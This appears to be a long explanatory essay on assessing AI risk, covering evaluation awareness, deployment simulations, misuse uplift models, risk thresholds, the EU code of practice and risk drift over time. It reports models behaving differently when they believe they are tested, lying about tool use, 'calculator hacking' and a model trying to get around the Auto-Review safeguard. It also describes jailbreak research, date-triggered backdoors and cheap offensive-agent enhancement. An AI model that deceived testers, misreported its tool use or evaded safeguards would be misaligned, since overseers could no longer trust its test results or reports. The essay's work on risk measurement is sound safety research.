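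A model can also mistake real use for a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 1 in 20 real conversations as evaluations, mostly when users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Such a mistake could be dangerous when a model is acting as an agent. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude reached real systems after being told that it had no internet access. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

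### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing that awareness. They find a pattern in the model's activations that goes with thoughts of being tested, then subtract it while the model works, a technique called steering. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. The notes in *Evaluation Awareness* report similar results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

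These results suggest that tests understate how readily the models help with misuse. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse. If so, the same suspicion would protect real users, and suppressing it in tests would make the model look worse than it is in practice.

Steering may also change more than researchers intend. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern they subtract may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse. The model might then comply more often only because the researchers weakened its refusals, and the usual steering experiment can't distinguish this from a real effect of evaluation awareness.

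*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model organism, which is a model built to have the trait that researchers want to study. A particular marker appeared in its output more often when researchers told the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation, and almost never when they told it that the scenario was not one. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend strongly on whether it thinks it is being tested, but it does not show that ordinary models have this trait.

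The effect of evaluation awareness may also depend on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between believing that a user is testing what the model can do and believing that the user is testing what it will refuse, and links the first belief to compliance. If a model thinks a dangerous request is an exam question, it might therefore answer when it would otherwise refuse, so evaluation awareness can make a test overstate risk as well as understate it.

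### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can also make the test harder to recognise by using real conversations. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations draw on production traffic. Its "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Because OpenAI chose them for their difficulty, the failure rate on them does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

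Deployment simulation, described earlier, instead uses a random sample of old conversations and has a new model write the next reply in each. This gives the simulation roughly the right mix of queries, and GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

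To check the realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated version was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. A more capable model might still detect differences that this one missed.

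OpenAI has since used the method before a release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review in 5% of cases and Astra in none.

### Predicted and observed rates

Unlike most safety tests, a deployment simulation makes a forecast that the developer can check after release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 deployments. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They settled the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the production results. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

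| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled and was 21 times higher than predicted. Based on that forecast, a developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model with a wide margin, and the actual rate would then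 have been 3.5 times the limit.

Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 too high. All five that were off by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model.

The 92% success rate mentioned earlier comes from a favourable subset, the 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

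Williams and colleagues had also preregistered a tougher comparison, against a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the results didn't support their hypothesis that it would be more accurate. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones where a forecast is most useful.

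Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one of the main suspected causes, a mismatch in how the two systems generated replies.

Predicted and observed rates can also agree when both are wrong, because the same automated judges produced both. If a judge misses half of all lies about tools, both rates will be half as high as they should be.

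Outside testers usually can't run such simulations on recent traffic because, as OpenAI notes, developers generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute, using 100,000 of its conversations for each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they are probably less informative about newer uses such as agents.

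The private data had gaps too. The main study left out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and conversations with attached files. It simulated only one reply at a time, so it couldn't show what a persistent user might get after several refusals.

Rare failures remain a problem even with ideal data. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Importance sampling or extreme-value forecasts might help estimate such risks from conversations already collected, but they can't make up for kinds of use that those conversations don't include, for instance when a new model has tools that its predecessor lacked and people start making new kinds of requests.

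## From harmful output to expected harm and an acceptable limit

A harmful output does no damage until someone acts on it. The hospital assistant gives 50,000 answers a year, which lead to about five harmful doses. If 1 in 100 of those doses kills the patient, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. The hospital needs an estimate of expected harm like this one before it can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

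More has to happen for an output to cause damage through deliberate misuse. Someone has to want to cause harm, get useful help from the model, keep working for weeks or months, and succeed at everything the model can't do for them. Dangerous instructions add almost nothing to the expected damage if nobody who asks for them can follow them, but a great deal if one in ten can.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published estimates of AI risk for mostly assessing only what models can do. It argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

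### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the remaining steps for one kind of misuse, in which novices use an AI assistant to try to cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The aim is to estimate uplift, the increase in expected damage compared with a world in which the developer never deployed the assistant. The inputs are:

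- a, the expected number of attempts per year.
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt.
- f<sub>T</sub>(t), the distribution of the time t that people invest in an attempt.
- p<sub>none</sub>(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t with no assistant.
- p<sub>pre</sub>(t), the same probability with an assistant that has no safeguards and answers everything.
- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to the unguarded assistant.
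- E(r), the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

Threat experts estimate the first four. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p<sub>pre</sub> and Q, and a red team measures E(r). The testers receive a representative set of harmful requests and try to get useful answers from the guarded assistant, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unguarded assistant gives. When the developer would normally ban a tester's account, it instead tells the tester and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The developer also pays the testers for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to test the safeguards less thoroughly.

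The uplift of the guarded assistant is the difference between two risks:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Each integral averages the probability of success over people who give up at different times. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage. The success curve for the guarded assistant comes from the unguarded one:

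$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, a person would make r requests in time r/Q. With them, the same person needs an extra E(r) to get equally far.

The paper's formula for R<sub>none</sub> contains p<sub>pre</sub> instead of p<sub>none</sub>, which must be a mistake. The paper defines p<sub>none</sub> as the curve for a world without the assistant but never uses it in an equation. With the printed formula, an assistant without any safeguards would have an uplift of zero, and adding safeguards would make the assistant appear to prevent attacks.

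### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Fifty people a year attempt a certain attack, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Novices with the unguarded assistant make one request a day. They never succeed in under two weeks, but their chance of success is 0.2% after one month, 2% after three months, 3% after four and 10% after twelve. Safeguards add three days of work to each request, so each takes four days instead of one. Twelve months with the guarded assistant therefore gets a person as far as three months with the unguarded one.

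| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 4 months | 40% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| Expected damage per year | | $7 million | $115 million | $14 million |

The uplift is $7 million a year with safeguards and would be $108 million without them. Anyone patient enough can get past the safeguards, but most people give up first, so the safeguards still prevent most of the damage. The formula as printed would give an uplift of −$101 million.

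Even the corrected formula can give a negative result. If the safeguards added eleven days to each request, a person would get only as far in twelve months as in one month with the unguarded assistant. Expected damage would be $1 million a year, $6 million less than if the assistant didn't exist. The result is negative because of the assumption that people keep struggling with the assistant even when they would do better without it. Some might, but a cautious developer would count the uplift as zero.

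### Assumptions that are false but adjustable

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but think that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk:

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
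4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer.
6. People aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

The second assumption could easily be false, because a helpful assistant may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. A developer can allow for this by using a higher value of a for the world with the assistant. The third matters less than it seems, since total expected damage is the sum of the expected damage from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. A problem does arise when one attacker shares a way around the safeguards, which raises everyone else's chance of success. The fourth ignores the possibility that the assistant helps attackers do more damage when they succeed, which would call for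 a higher value of D.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the experts' guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the experts put D ten times too high, the uplift will also be ten times too high. The ratio of the risks with and without the assistant is less sensitive to such errors. In the example, the guarded assistant doubles the expected damage whatever the values of a and D, provided that they are the same in both cases.

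Exaggerating every input to be safe can cause repeated false alarms, which burden developers needlessly. The approach also works best for harms that require an attacker to make many requests over a long period, and Clymer and colleagues leave harms that someone could cause quickly as an open problem. If there are many routes to the same harm, it is hard to write a representative set of requests. However, the model can include defences outside the AI system, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. These defences lower D or the probability of success and leave E(r) unchanged.

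### Risk models filled in by experts

The uplift model covers one route to harm and represents everything an attacker does with a single curve. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, want developers to write scenarios that lay out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and then estimate the probability and severity of each step. They say that people in AI usually do these two tasks separately, and estimate whatever is easy to measure instead of what the scenarios show to be important.

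One of the tools reviewed is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point to each event from the events that influence it. Each event has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of its causes. If there is no data for a table, experts fill it in. A computer can then calculate the probability of the final harm and update it when someone learns more about an earlier step.

The arrows matter because steps often share a cause. Suppose an attack on a hospital's network has two steps, breaking in and then disabling the backups. Skilled attackers have a 90% chance at each step and novices 10%, and one attacker in ten is skilled. The average chance of success is 18% at each step. Multiplying 18% by 18% gives about 3.2% for the whole attack, but the correct answer is 9%:

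$$0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$$

Half of the attackers who get through the first step are skilled, so their average chance at the second step is 50%, not 18%. A network with an arrow from skill to each step gives the correct figure. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

Experts may also disagree widely. If three of them put the probability of a step at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7% and the geometric mean is 1%, so the choice of average changes the risk estimate nearly fourfold. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which experts answer set questions and someone checks how well calibrated their judgements are. They also want the uncertainty reported openly. A Monte Carlo simulation can do this by drawing values from each expert's range thousands of times and showing how widely the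 results vary.

A network is mainly useful for showing which of the experts' numbers most influence the result, so that people know what to measure next. It doesn't make those numbers more accurate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI models.

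### Rating whole occupations

Experts can fill in a network for a handful of scenarios, but not for every job in which people might use AI. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues tried a much quicker method. They had six language models rate 609 tasks for risk and reward, each from 0 to 5. The tasks came from 27 computer occupations in O*NET, a standard database of job descriptions. Risk meant the extra harm from having an expert work with a language model instead of alone. Reward meant the time or money saved at the same quality, after allowing for the expert's checks. They averaged the models' ratings and weighted each task by its importance, relevance and frequency.

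They call the result "doubly jagged" because both the benefits and the risks of AI vary unevenly from task to task. Risk varied more than reward:

| Occupation | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information security engineers | 4.16 | 3.46 |
| Software developers | 2.99 | 3.89 |
| Web developers | 2.55 | 3.94 |
| Video game designers | 1.50 | 3.91 |
| Pharmacists | 4.33 | 2.79 |

The rating for pharmacists comes from an extension to healthcare and law, where risk exceeded reward in 99 of 108 occupations. The prompt printed in the paper includes a worked example that gives a pharmacist's advice on doses and interactions a risk rating of 5. If the extension used the same prompt, the models' rating for pharmacists partly repeats that example.

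Six human experts reviewed a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with the reward ratings 97.2% of the time and with the risk ratings 92.6% of the time. They saw the models' average scores and a summary of the models' reasons before answering, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same ratings independently. The models' average risk ratings also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 3.63 and Qwen3-80B's only 2.22, even though Chawla and colleagues had tuned the prompt to maximise agreement between models.

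They also compared 144 of the tasks with a survey of workers. Tasks that workers said needed more expertise tended to have a smaller surplus of reward over risk, which makes sense. But the survey measured things like expertise and uncertainty, not the harm AI would add, so it can't confirm the risk ratings.

The scale is flawed because it combines the size of the harm with the chance of catching it in one number. A rating of 2 or less means experts can easily detect or fix the model's mistakes, while 4 or more means the risk is high and hard to detect. Chawla and colleagues then subtract risk from reward, as if a point of saved time could cancel a point of injury or a leaked database. The ratings are useful for deciding which tasks deserve a proper risk estimate first, but they can't show that any task is safe, since a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to a known number of accidents.

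A task description also leaves out most of the setting. The most disputed case was a network administrator's task of backing up data and recovering it after a disaster, which the models rated 3.17 for risk. Some reviewers thought this was too low. They disagreed because they had different ideas of how far the model would be involved, and nobody had specified the setting (S in the general claim).

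### Absolute limits and capability thresholds

Once expected harm has been estimated, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

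A limit on expected harm needs to specify what it applies to, such as each company or the whole industry. If a regulator allows each AI company to add $10 million of expected damage a year, ten companies can add $100 million in total.

The main attraction of a risk threshold is that it limits risk itself, which is what people care about. A developer that sets one in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Setting the limit also requires value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety, and how to handle uncertainty. They see regulators as having the most legitimacy to make those judgements.

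For now, they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model must not reach without further safeguards. In the worked example, suppose the limit is $10 million of added damage a year. Each increase of 0.1 percentage points in novices' average success adds $5 million of damage, so an assistant without safeguards reaches the limit when it raises that average from 0.14% to 0.34%. The developer then looks for a test score that corresponds to 0.34% and requires safeguards for any model that scores higher.

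A test score is much easier to obtain than an estimate of damage, but the threshold can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. For example, if the number of attempts doubled, the same $10 million limit would be reached at 0.24%. The link between laboratory scores and real-world success is also weak, and Touzet and colleagues list it among the problems that most need research.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities or risk estimates. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough. The code sets no numerical limit,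 but it requires each company to explain why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold, which is close to requiring C and P.

### Comparison with a reference

Another approach is to compare the system with an alternative. The uplift model compares it with a world without the assistant. For everyday work, the natural comparison is often with a person doing the same job. On the ward, the hospital assistant leads to 1 harmful dose per 10,000 answers, below the hospital's limit of 2. But if nurses would otherwise phone a pharmacist, and that leads to only 0.5 harmful doses per 10,000 answers, the assistant is worse than the alternative even though it meets the limit. At home, the assistant leads to 20 harmful doses per 10,000 answers, far above the limit. But if patients would otherwise guess from old leaflets, and that leads to 40, removing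 the assistant would double the harm.

If a system's risk is judged against the alternative, the result depends on what people would do without the system. This comparison can also make a high level of risk acceptable if the alternative is bad enough, while an absolute limit can rule out a system that would be an improvement.

The reference can also be a model that has already gone through an assessment. The EU code has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, which a provider compares with a "safe reference model". The provider must explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why both models meet the criteria. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance, which measures capability rather than harm.

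A model that qualifies receives less outside scrutiny. Its provider doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to monitor it after release for the same systemic risk. The wiki article says that the provider may also skip the external evaluation otherwise required, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that it needn't publish summaries of its safety reports. But the code's rule on acceptance doesn't exempt such models. The provider may proceed only if it has determined that the model's own risks are acceptable, so being as safe as an approved model is not enough.

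This precaution is sensible because small increases accumulate when each model becomes the reference for the next. If every release may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Keeping the original reference avoids this problem, at least until the world has changed so much that the comparison is no longer meaningful.

The code uses a different comparison for protecting a model from theft. A company doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. This exemption depends on what other companies have released, so a model can become exempt without any change to its own capabilities.

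### One assistant, five standards

The guarded assistant in the worked example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The limits below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Standard | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected damage from such attacks | $20 million a year | $14 million | Pass |
| Damage added to a world without the assistant | $10 million a year | $7 million | Pass |
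| Percentage increase over a world without the assistant | 10% | 100% | Fail |
| Capability of the model without safeguards | 0.34% average success | 2.3% | Fail |
| Expected damage with an earlier, accepted assistant | $16 million a year | $14 million | Pass |

The assistant and its users are the same in every row. The developer may still be able to release the assistant even though it fails the capability threshold, since failing usually leads to a demand for safeguards, which this assistant already has. The failure in the third row is harder to fix. A regulator who cares about total damage may reasonably accept the doubling because the starting number is small, but one who thinks that no company should make such attacks noticeably more likely will not.

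The table also treats the estimates as exact. If the experts could say only that the assistant adds between $1 million and $50 million of harm a year, they could not tell whether it was within the $10 million limit. The EU code requires a safety margin for this reason but lets the company decide its size.

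## Whether the risk of an unchanged system changes over time

If a model's weights and sampling settings stay the same, each possible answer to the same full input will have the same probability next year as it does today. The full input is everything the model reads, including its standing instructions, earlier messages and any documents the system looks up. The hardware and software that run the model also have to stay the same, because changing them can introduce small numerical differences. Even under these conditions, the risk of using the model can still rise or fall, because it depends on more than the model's outputs.

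### Four quantities that people confuse

In the hospital example, about 5 of the assistant's 50,000 answers a year lead to a harmful dose and 1 in 100 of those doses is fatal, so each answer has a 1 in a million chance of leading to a death. That figure is easily confused with three others:

| Quantity | Hospital example | What changes it if everything else stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a death per answer | 1 in a million | Nothing |
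| Chance of at least one death per year | 4.9% | More or fewer answers per year |
| Chance of at least one death over ten years | 39% | A longer or shorter period |
| The hospital's estimate of any of these | Depends on its latest evidence | New evidence |

Cumulative risk rises with time even if the yearly risk is constant. If the chance of an accident is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over ten years is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%, by the same calculation used for the steps of an agent's task. The system is no more dangerous in the tenth year than in the first. If the first nine years pass without an accident, the chance of one in the tenth is still 1%.

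The cumulative figure looks very different if the yearly risk moves:

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Stays the same | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Grows by half every year | 13% | 73% |

An estimate can change while the risk stays the same. If the hospital reviews more answers and finds 3 harmful ones per 1,000 instead of 2, its patients are in no more danger than before, but the earlier estimate was too low. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, at least part of the increase was this kind of correction.

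### What moves around a fixed model

The expected harm in a period t is

$$H_t = N_t\sum_c w_t(c)\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,d_t(x,c)$$

N<sub>t</sub> is the number of queries, w<sub>t</sub>(c) is the share of them with full input c, p(x | c) is the probability that the model answers with x, and d<sub>t</sub>(x, c) is the average damage that follows from that answer. The probability p has no subscript t because freezing the weights holds it constant, but the other three can change even when the model doesn't.

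A change in the mix of users changes w. If a fifth of the hospital's questions came to be about newborns, for whom the assistant makes four times as many errors, the five harmful doses a year would become eight. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls a shift in the inputs data drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. If a health authority halves the recommended dose of a drug, an answer that was correct last year becomes an overdose, so its d rises even though the model is as likely to give it as before.

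Attackers learn from each other. Most people who try to get around a model's safeguards may not want to hurt anyone, but they publish what they find, and the model then receives more of the inputs it handles worst. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of attacking models at AISI. Davies's team has broken every model it tried, and has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improved. An old, unpatched model will face attacks that didn't exist when its developer tested it.

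New tools can make the same weights more capable. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Programs that run the model as an agent used to stall a few minutes into each hour, and the higher limit makes them usable. Start-ups sell them to ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country, and that others have been stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company changed the system by relaxing the limit, but it did not change the model. An outside programmer could also make the model more capable by writing a better agent program, without the company changing anything.

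Finally, two inputs that look the same to the user may differ, because many systems add the date or notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. A model could in principle behave well when the date is before 2027 and badly afterwards, and no test run in 2026 with the true date would reveal this. Testers can check for it by putting false dates in the prompt. Stored notes are harder to cover because each user builds up a different set.

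### When the product changes under the same name

When a customer complains that an assistant has become less reliable, the assistant itself may have changed. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses, warns that providers update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes. Answering one question may also take several model calls, for instance to check the question's safety, classify it, rewrite it and format the reply, and a change to the model behind any of them can alter the result. The supplier may also revise the instructions or the documents that the system consults. The customer's own code will look the same through all of these changes.

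The hospital can ask the supplier for a dated version and name that version as S in its safety claim. This limits P because, according to *AI Assurance*, providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A three-year claim would have to cover at least one replacement that nobody has tested yet.

The hospital can also repeat a fixed set of questions at intervals, but it needs a lot of them. If an update doubled the harmful answers from 2 to 4 per 1,000, the hospital would need about 12,000 answers from before the update and 12,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Changes in style or in how often the assistant refuses would show up much sooner, but the hospital couldn't tell from them whether the assistant had become more dangerous.

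### After a universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues, whose uplift model estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the damage novices cause, also simulated what happens if the assistant's safeguards suddenly fail. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which is a simple way to reword any question so that the assistant answers as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate the jailbreak allows.

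Across many simulated deployments, the yearly risk levels off once the assistant has been in use for many months. After a jailbreak appears, the risk climbs quickly and then levels off again, much higher, even though the model's weights have not changed. In the published example, it crosses the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak.

The delay exists because attempts take time. Nobody has benefited from the jailbreak on the day it appears, and a novice who needs months of help can't get it all at once. The developer has until the limit is crossed to notice the problem and either repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for the response, which fits within the three months.

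Three months isn't a general result. In the invented example of the previous section, the guarded assistant led to $14 million of expected damage a year, and the unguarded one to $115 million. If successful attacks come at the end of an attempt, and the chance of success rises in straight lines between the figures given there, a universal jailbreak would have this effect:

| Time since the jailbreak | Expected damage, as a yearly rate |
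|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million |
| 1 month | $36 million |
| 3 months | $70 million |
| 4 months | $89 million |
| 12 months | $115 million |

The developer would have about ten days to respond if the limit were $20 million, and three months if it were $70 million. The time allowed for a response therefore depends on how far the initial risk was below the limit and on how long attacks take. Clymer and colleagues doubt that any developer could respond quickly enough to harms that someone could cause within days.

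Their month also starts when the developer identifies the danger, not when the jailbreak appears. If attackers kept the method to themselves for ten weeks, a response that took another month would come too late even in the published example. This is why they want a red team to keep searching for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, including on social media and black markets, and the developer to pay people who report them. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, whose arrival would shorten the delay. Restricting access doesn't remove the answers people already have, so some of the added risk would remain for a while after the repair.

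### What $36 of computing can add

People can also modify a model or the software around it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could gain this way from one published model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, without help from experts or a stronger model. The initial agent solved 58% of 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. With eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, an attacker could raise that figure to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, for less than $36.

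Part of this gain comes from repeated attempts. The 58% is the success rate for a single attempt, while the higher figure applies when the attacker can reset the target after a failure. If each attempt at every exercise had an independent 58% chance, two attempts would give 82%. In practice a second attempt helps less, because some exercises are harder than others. An attacker guessing at a copy of a password file can start over as often as they like, but one attacking a live login page may be locked out after a few failures, so a small budget achieves much less there. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately, and allowing more attempts and longer runs until the scores stop rising.

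The experiment shows how the risk could change over time, but it doesn't measure that change because it describes what was possible at one moment. The published file stays the same, but the risk of publishing it includes everything people can make from it, and that grows as computing gets cheaper and good methods spread. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary for general readers, describes a "bubble" of risk around a model, whose size depends on what an attacker can change. The essay suggests that this may be more useful to a court than a single test score, because negligence law in the United States considers whether a risk was foreseeable. A developer would presumably struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a modification that costs $36.

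The exercises were easy, and one small open model from 2024 can't show how much an attacker would gain from the models of late 2026. A stronger model might gain less in relative terms because it already solves most of the tasks.

### How the same model can become less dangerous

Every factor that can raise the risk of an unchanged system can also lower it. A model that can exploit a particular software flaw is a danger only to machines that still have the flaw. If owners repair a fifth of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, only 7% are left after a year, and the same model's exploit would do about a fourteenth of the damage it would have done at the start.

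Clymer and colleagues point out that AI can contribute to such defences, for example by finding and repairing flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers use them. People also adapt. Employees who have learned to confirm payment requests by phone are harder to deceive with a well-written email, whichever model wrote it.

A developer that hosts its model can also improve the safeguards around it. Clymer and colleagues describe an assistant whose developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for both the assistant and its filters every 24 hours. Retraining the assistant changes its weights, but the developer could update the filters alone. Davies reports that AISI needed about 10 minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours to break another released six months later. Because the models were different, the comparison can't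 show that either one became safer over time. But Davies attributes the improvement more to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, than to cleverer models. A developer could add such classifiers to an old model too, though they won't cover every kind of harmful request. On a single model, AISI needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests.

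If the hosted model becomes too dangerous anyway, its developer can still limit what people do with it, as long as the weights are not public. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on particular users, the number of requests, features and types of use, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. In their story, the company brings back the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

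A model's *uplift* can fall without the world becoming any safer. Once a rival releases something equally capable, removing the first model would prevent very little harm. Uplift also becomes harder to measure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that it will become increasingly difficult to find out what attackers achieve without advanced AI, because AI is becoming part of their ordinary work. Comparing outcomes with and without the assistant may eventually require experiments with recruited participants.

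### Which direction wins

The two directions often take turns. In this invented example, someone publishes the weights of a model that can exploit a common flaw. Attackers gradually learn how to use it, while owners gradually repair their machines:

| Months after release | Attackers who know how | Machines still vulnerable | Risk, as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
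| 6 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 24 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The risk more than doubles, then falls to half its initial level. An assessment on the day of release would miss the peak, and someone assessing the system after two years might conclude that the early worries had been exaggerated.

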